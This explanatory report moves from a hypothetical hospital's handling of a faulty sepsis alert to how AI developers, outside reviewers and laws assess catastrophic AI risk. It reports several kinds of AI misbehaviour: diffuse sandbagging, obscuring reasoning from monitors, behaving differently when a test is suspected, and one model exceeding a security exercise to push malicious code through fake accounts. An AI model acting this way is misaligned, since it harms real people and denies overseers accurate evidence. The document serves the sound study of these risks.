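Suppose a restart resends an old laboratory file, the check on dates fails, and a technician discovers the problem two days later. The hospital could respond in this order:

1. Protect patients. The IT desk phones the wards, the senior nurse on each shift switches the alert off, and nurses return to checking patients for sepsis on a fixed schedule.
2. Keep the evidence. A technician saves the logs, the old file and the model version before anyone repairs anything.
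3. Find the patients affected. The team runs the model again with the correct results and lists everyone who should have had an alert. Doctors see those patients immediately.
4. Find the cause and fix it, including the reason the date check failed.
5. Test the repair by sending another old file.
6. Report to the committee, which decides whether and when the alert can restart.

The third step is needed because a patient who missed an alert yesterday may still be untreated today, but it is easy to forget once new results arrive and the technical problem seems to be over.

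Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works well when the new version caused the fault. It wouldn't help with an old laboratory file, because the earlier model would read the same file. Naveed and colleagues suggest a catalogue that matches each cause to a response, such as cutting off a faulty data source, switching to a backup model or asking people to check the outputs. When the hospital rolls back the model, it also has to restore the earlier alert threshold, since the same score can mean different things in two versions. The hospital should practise a rollback before it needs one, in case the old version no longer works with the current data.

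If the alert leads to earlier treatment for 25 patients a month, switching it off for two days would mean later treatment for about two patients. That is acceptable when staff might otherwise take the absence of an alert as a sign that patients are well. However, nurses who have relied on the alert for two years may be out of practice at finding sepsis without it, so the manual checks need rehearsing too.

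Staff should report near misses as well as injuries, and should not be punished for doing so. A case of sepsis that the model missed but a nurse caught is as informative about the model as a missed case that ended in death, but the nurse may see nothing to report because the patient recovered. Some incidents must also be reported to the supplier or a regulator, and the hospital should decide in advance who sends those reports.

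Reports alone can't show that a system is safe. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* notes that data on medical devices already in use suffer from underreporting, late signals and missing figures on total use. Such data are better for spotting trends than for confirming safety. The hypothetical hospital could compensate by reading the records of ten randomly chosen missed cases each month, whether or not anyone complained.

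### Retirement

An organisation should retire a system when its benefits no longer justify its risks, or when nobody is left to maintain it. The sepsis alert might no longer be worth keeping if doctors began to recognise nearly every case without it, or if a better model became available. The alert's approval ends on 30 June 2027 unless the committee renews it.

Before switching the alert off for good, the hospital has to find out which other people and programs use its scores. If the bed-planning program still read them, it might treat missing scores as zero and move sick patients out of monitored beds. The owner should warn staff of the date, arrange the manual checks, remove the system's access to patient records and keep the logs for as long as someone may need to investigate a past case. For a few months afterwards, the hospital should keep measuring how long patients with sepsis wait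 for antibiotics, because a longer wait would suggest that the alert helped more than the committee thought.

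## How developers of the most capable AI models report risks to reviewers

About 1,200 of the invented hospital's inpatients develop sepsis each year, so it could settle many arguments about its sepsis alert by counting cases. But Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to convince reviewers of their conclusions about harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people.

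### Tests in place of frequencies

The same general-purpose model can draft letters for a hospital, write software for a bank and run experiments for the company that trained it. Developers can't assess every use, so they choose a few kinds of severe harm and ask whether the model could contribute to them in any of its uses.

Past experience provides little evidence about how often catastrophic harms will occur. If an event hasn't occurred in T years, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/T per year, so three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate as high as one a year. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't.

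Developers rely on three kinds of tests. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried or if a user asked. Behavioural tests measure whether it tends to deceive people, break out of its restrictions or do other things nobody wanted. Safeguard tests measure how often filters and monitors stop the model from doing such things. The case for low risk is simplest when a model lacks a dangerous ability, because its behaviour and the safeguards then matter much less. If the model has the ability, the developer has to show either that the model won't use it or that safeguards would stop the model, and both are harder to show.

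These reports cover catastrophes, so they are of limited use to most customers. The supplier of the invented hospital's drafting assistant could truthfully report a low risk of severe harm even if the assistant put ten wrong doses a month into discharge letters. The hospital would still have to measure those errors itself.

### Thresholds and deciders at three companies

Each company has a framework that describes dangerous levels of ability and what the company will do when a model reaches one.

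| Framework | Severe risks covered | What a threshold triggers | Who reviews and who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Additional safeguards | Internal critics comment; the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version of April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leaders decide; a board committee oversees them |
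| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version of September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A safety case before release and, for some research abilities, before large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies review the case and approve the release |

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer and users don't want. The other risks come mainly from people misusing a model or from AI research moving faster than anyone can oversee.

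The thresholds are written descriptions, which the company must match to test results. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" level covers models that could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has one threshold for help with known weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for help with novel weapons (CB-2). *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model above CB-1 but below CB-2.

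In all three companies, the people who make the final release decision also run the business that profits from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial check on management, though management still makes the release decision. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the company has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

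The frameworks can also change at short notice. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, partly to improve transparency and accountability, and the new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for this provision is that a company that holds back alone may not make the world any safer, but it also makes the acceptable level of risk depend partly on the least careful competitor.

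Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, adopted since the previous report. Better knowledge may justify both changes, but a reviewer should ask for each model's results under both the old and new thresholds, for the same reason that the hospital's board records its old limits.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report, step by step

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as numbered claims. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. The report describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and doesn't plan to release it, so a review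 that began only at release would never cover it.

The misalignment argument is the most formal of the three.

| Step | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low |
| Evidence on ability | The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly |
| Evidence on behaviour | Known faults should cause little harm; a severe hidden fault that affects the model everywhere is very unlikely; one that appears only in some situations should cause little harm on average |
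| Safeguards | Automated review of what models did inside the company, isolated environments, human review of code changes, software that blocks some actions, protection against theft of the model |
| Residual risk | "Low", previously "very low" |
| Stated doubts | Covert abilities may be stronger than believed; abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow; models may recognise tests more often than believed; faults limited to certain situations may be more harmful and harder to find than expected |

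Anthropic's most important claim is that a severe hidden fault affecting the model everywhere is very unlikely. If that is wrong, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Four pieces of evidence support the claim. Experience with earlier models and the company's tests of the finished models each make such a fault "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour and an examination of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

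None of the four pieces of evidence is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose two checks each miss one fault in five. If their misses are independent, only one fault in 25 gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. Similarly, if the earlier and current models behaved well whenever they suspected a test, both could have passed their tests for that reason. Reviewers should ask which of the four pieces would still hold in that case. The examination of the training process probably would, at least in part.

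The safeguards claim distinguishes reversible harms from irreversible ones. It also separately covers what Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many research tasks, with no single failure bad enough to attract attention. A filter that blocks dangerous actions wouldn't catch this, because each action looks like an ordinary mistake.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. Anthropic also rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. A news report republished by Webull explains that the most concrete tests have begun to saturate, meaning that models score so well that the tests can no longer measure improvement. Saturated tests can still show that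 a model has reached a certain level.

The report also discloses failures in Anthropic's own process. According to Mowshowitz's list, the company exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and failed to monitor some unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to make it look harmless whatever it does. The company deserves credit for publishing these failures, which outsiders would probably not have found, but the failures also show that the safeguards the report relies on don't always operate as described.

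The document includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors of logic, but it can't count as independent evidence about Claude, because a model with a serious hidden fault would be an unreliable reviewer.

Anthropic's policy also requires an update when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company broke this rule with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The dispute is about when a release begins. If a company lets selected partners use a model before announcing it, it should publish its analysis before they start, because the model can already do harm at that point.

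### What outside reviewers saw and what changed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published the most detailed outside reviews of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. METR received the unredacted report and other materials. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

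Anthropic revised the document during the review. METR (2026) assessed a version dated 11 February and then one dated 3 March, and expected the public report to change to match the second. It published its findings on both, so readers can see what it thought before and after the revision.

A second review was more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) saw additional non-public material and again reviewed the argument twice, the second time taking into account expected changes to the public text. Even the updated METR *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still have been very low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". The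 change is consistent with METR's criticism, but the company gave the saturated tests as a reason for its lower confidence, so the review's influence is uncertain.

METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Outside readers need such a statement because they can't otherwise tell whether something important was removed. Anthropic similarly asks its internal Stress-Testing Team, and outside reviewers who see the redacted text, to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

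The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does its own testing and so depends less on what a company chooses to show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an incident during this testing in July 2026. The institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code.

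The institute and the company both investigated and published their findings on the same day in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. Because of the incident, the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests.

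These reviewers are expert and fairly independent, but they can't stop a release, so they meet only part of bank supervisors' definition of effective challenge. They also can't do a review unless they are invited or voluntarily given access. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, although the report raised a risk rating and changed two thresholds.

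### Duties under EU, Californian and New York law

Companies have to report some risks by law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must show that they meet the duties another way.

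| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Reports to authorities | Information for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 | To the EU's AI Office: the company's safety framework, a report on each model by its release, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce the risk |
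| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | To the Office of Emergency Services: summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | The safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services: safety incidents within 72 hours | The safety framework and reports on new models, much as in California |

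The European model report comes closest to what a reviewer needs. The developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It normally also has to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The developer can delay the full report for a limited time if it sends an interim report first.

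California's law places the most duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These companies must also report on internal use, which would cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2 that customers never see. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could face legal consequences for rating a risk "low" if it had evidence that the risk was higher.

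California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Mythos 5 deceived an outside software developer during someone else's test, so this may not count as an incident, even though it affected real people.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. None of these rules sets a maximum acceptable risk, and neither does the draft European standard for AI risk management.

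### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

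The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards exist. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with rules that somebody else wrote, but until February an AI auditor can do little more than check whether a company follows its own framework, which is easy if the framework is lenient. The first month would be a sensible time to settle whether the auditors can see unredacted reports, interview staff without a manager present and examine models the company uses only internally. The companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, so it also matters who can dismiss them.

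### Models that recognise tests

Outside reviewers, regulators and auditors all rely on tests, and the newest models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

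A "low risk" finding is weaker if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Suppose a tester runs an invented test 1,000 times and sees no bad behaviour. If every run is informative, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of the runs and always behaves well when it does. The results look the same, but only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the upper limit rises to about 7%.

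That is the extreme case, since a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it, and one that does may still behave as it would anywhere else. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the remaining 4% of runs without writing it down. The 96% figure therefore means that good behaviour in this test is weaker evidence of safety than the number of runs suggests, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous.

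Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored high on this measure for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure test awareness but objects that the company gives little or no estimate of its effect. These figures show that the belief influenced choices in many transcripts, but not whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

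Anthropic lists among the limits of its August report that a model may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it, and accepts that this reduces confidence in the results. It asks Claude to behave the same way in either case, in the document describing the character it wants the model to have. To support its case, it cites the training process, limits on the models' covert abilities, and the monitoring of real use inside the company, in addition to behavioural tests.

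The last reply is the best one, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. But monitoring has problems too. Companies commonly have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. If both the tests and the monitors become less informative, the "low" rating depends more on physical and software barriers and on experience with earlier models, which is the weaker support because a new model may differ from them.

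In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They repeated the July exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. The original incident supports their recommendation because the people in it were real, and a model that can mistake real people for part of a test can make the same mistake in production.

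To measure the effect that cheema asks about, developers could run the same tests with and without the model's internal signals linked to suspicion of being tested, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real tasks. If the rates of bad behaviour were close, a "low" rating would be easier to accept. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, reviewers should treat "low" as a highly uncertain expert judgement.

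### Sudden jumps in ability

Capability tests might also fail to give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability, even if models never recognised that they were being tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and thinks it unlikely that so gradual an improvement has crossed it. But he expects some later model to bring a step change, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

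He argues that the scores rise a little with each model and the company judges that they haven't risen enough to cross the threshold, but nobody outside the company knows what score would be enough. Experts still find failures of judgement in the model's work, which are part of the case that it remains below the threshold. If someone found a way to work around these failures, a model could become much more dangerous even if no earlier score had clearly indicated the risk.

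*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes setting intermediate levels in advance as a partial remedy. With a single end-point threshold, a company can cite any missing ability to argue that its model hasn't crossed it. Under the proposal, partial evidence would trigger a response, and the company would have to justify not responding. Google DeepMind's framework already includes alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Such levels work well when ability grows steadily. But if scores on an invented scale went 4, 5, 6 and then 11, and the dangerous level was 10, an alert set at 8 would go off only after the model had passed the dangerous level.

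Protection against a jump therefore has to be in place before a test detects it. Anthropic partly does this by releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer. If the company has underestimated the model's ability, Fable's safeguards still restrict the most dangerous uses by the public. They don't protect against misuse by an approved organisation or against the model's behaviour inside Anthropic.

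A risk rating can be very close to a threshold, as it was for automated research. In August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. An estimate of 1.9 with a range that reaches 3 can't show that the true figure is below 2. As with the hospital's limits, the developer should decide in advance which end of the range to compare with the threshold.
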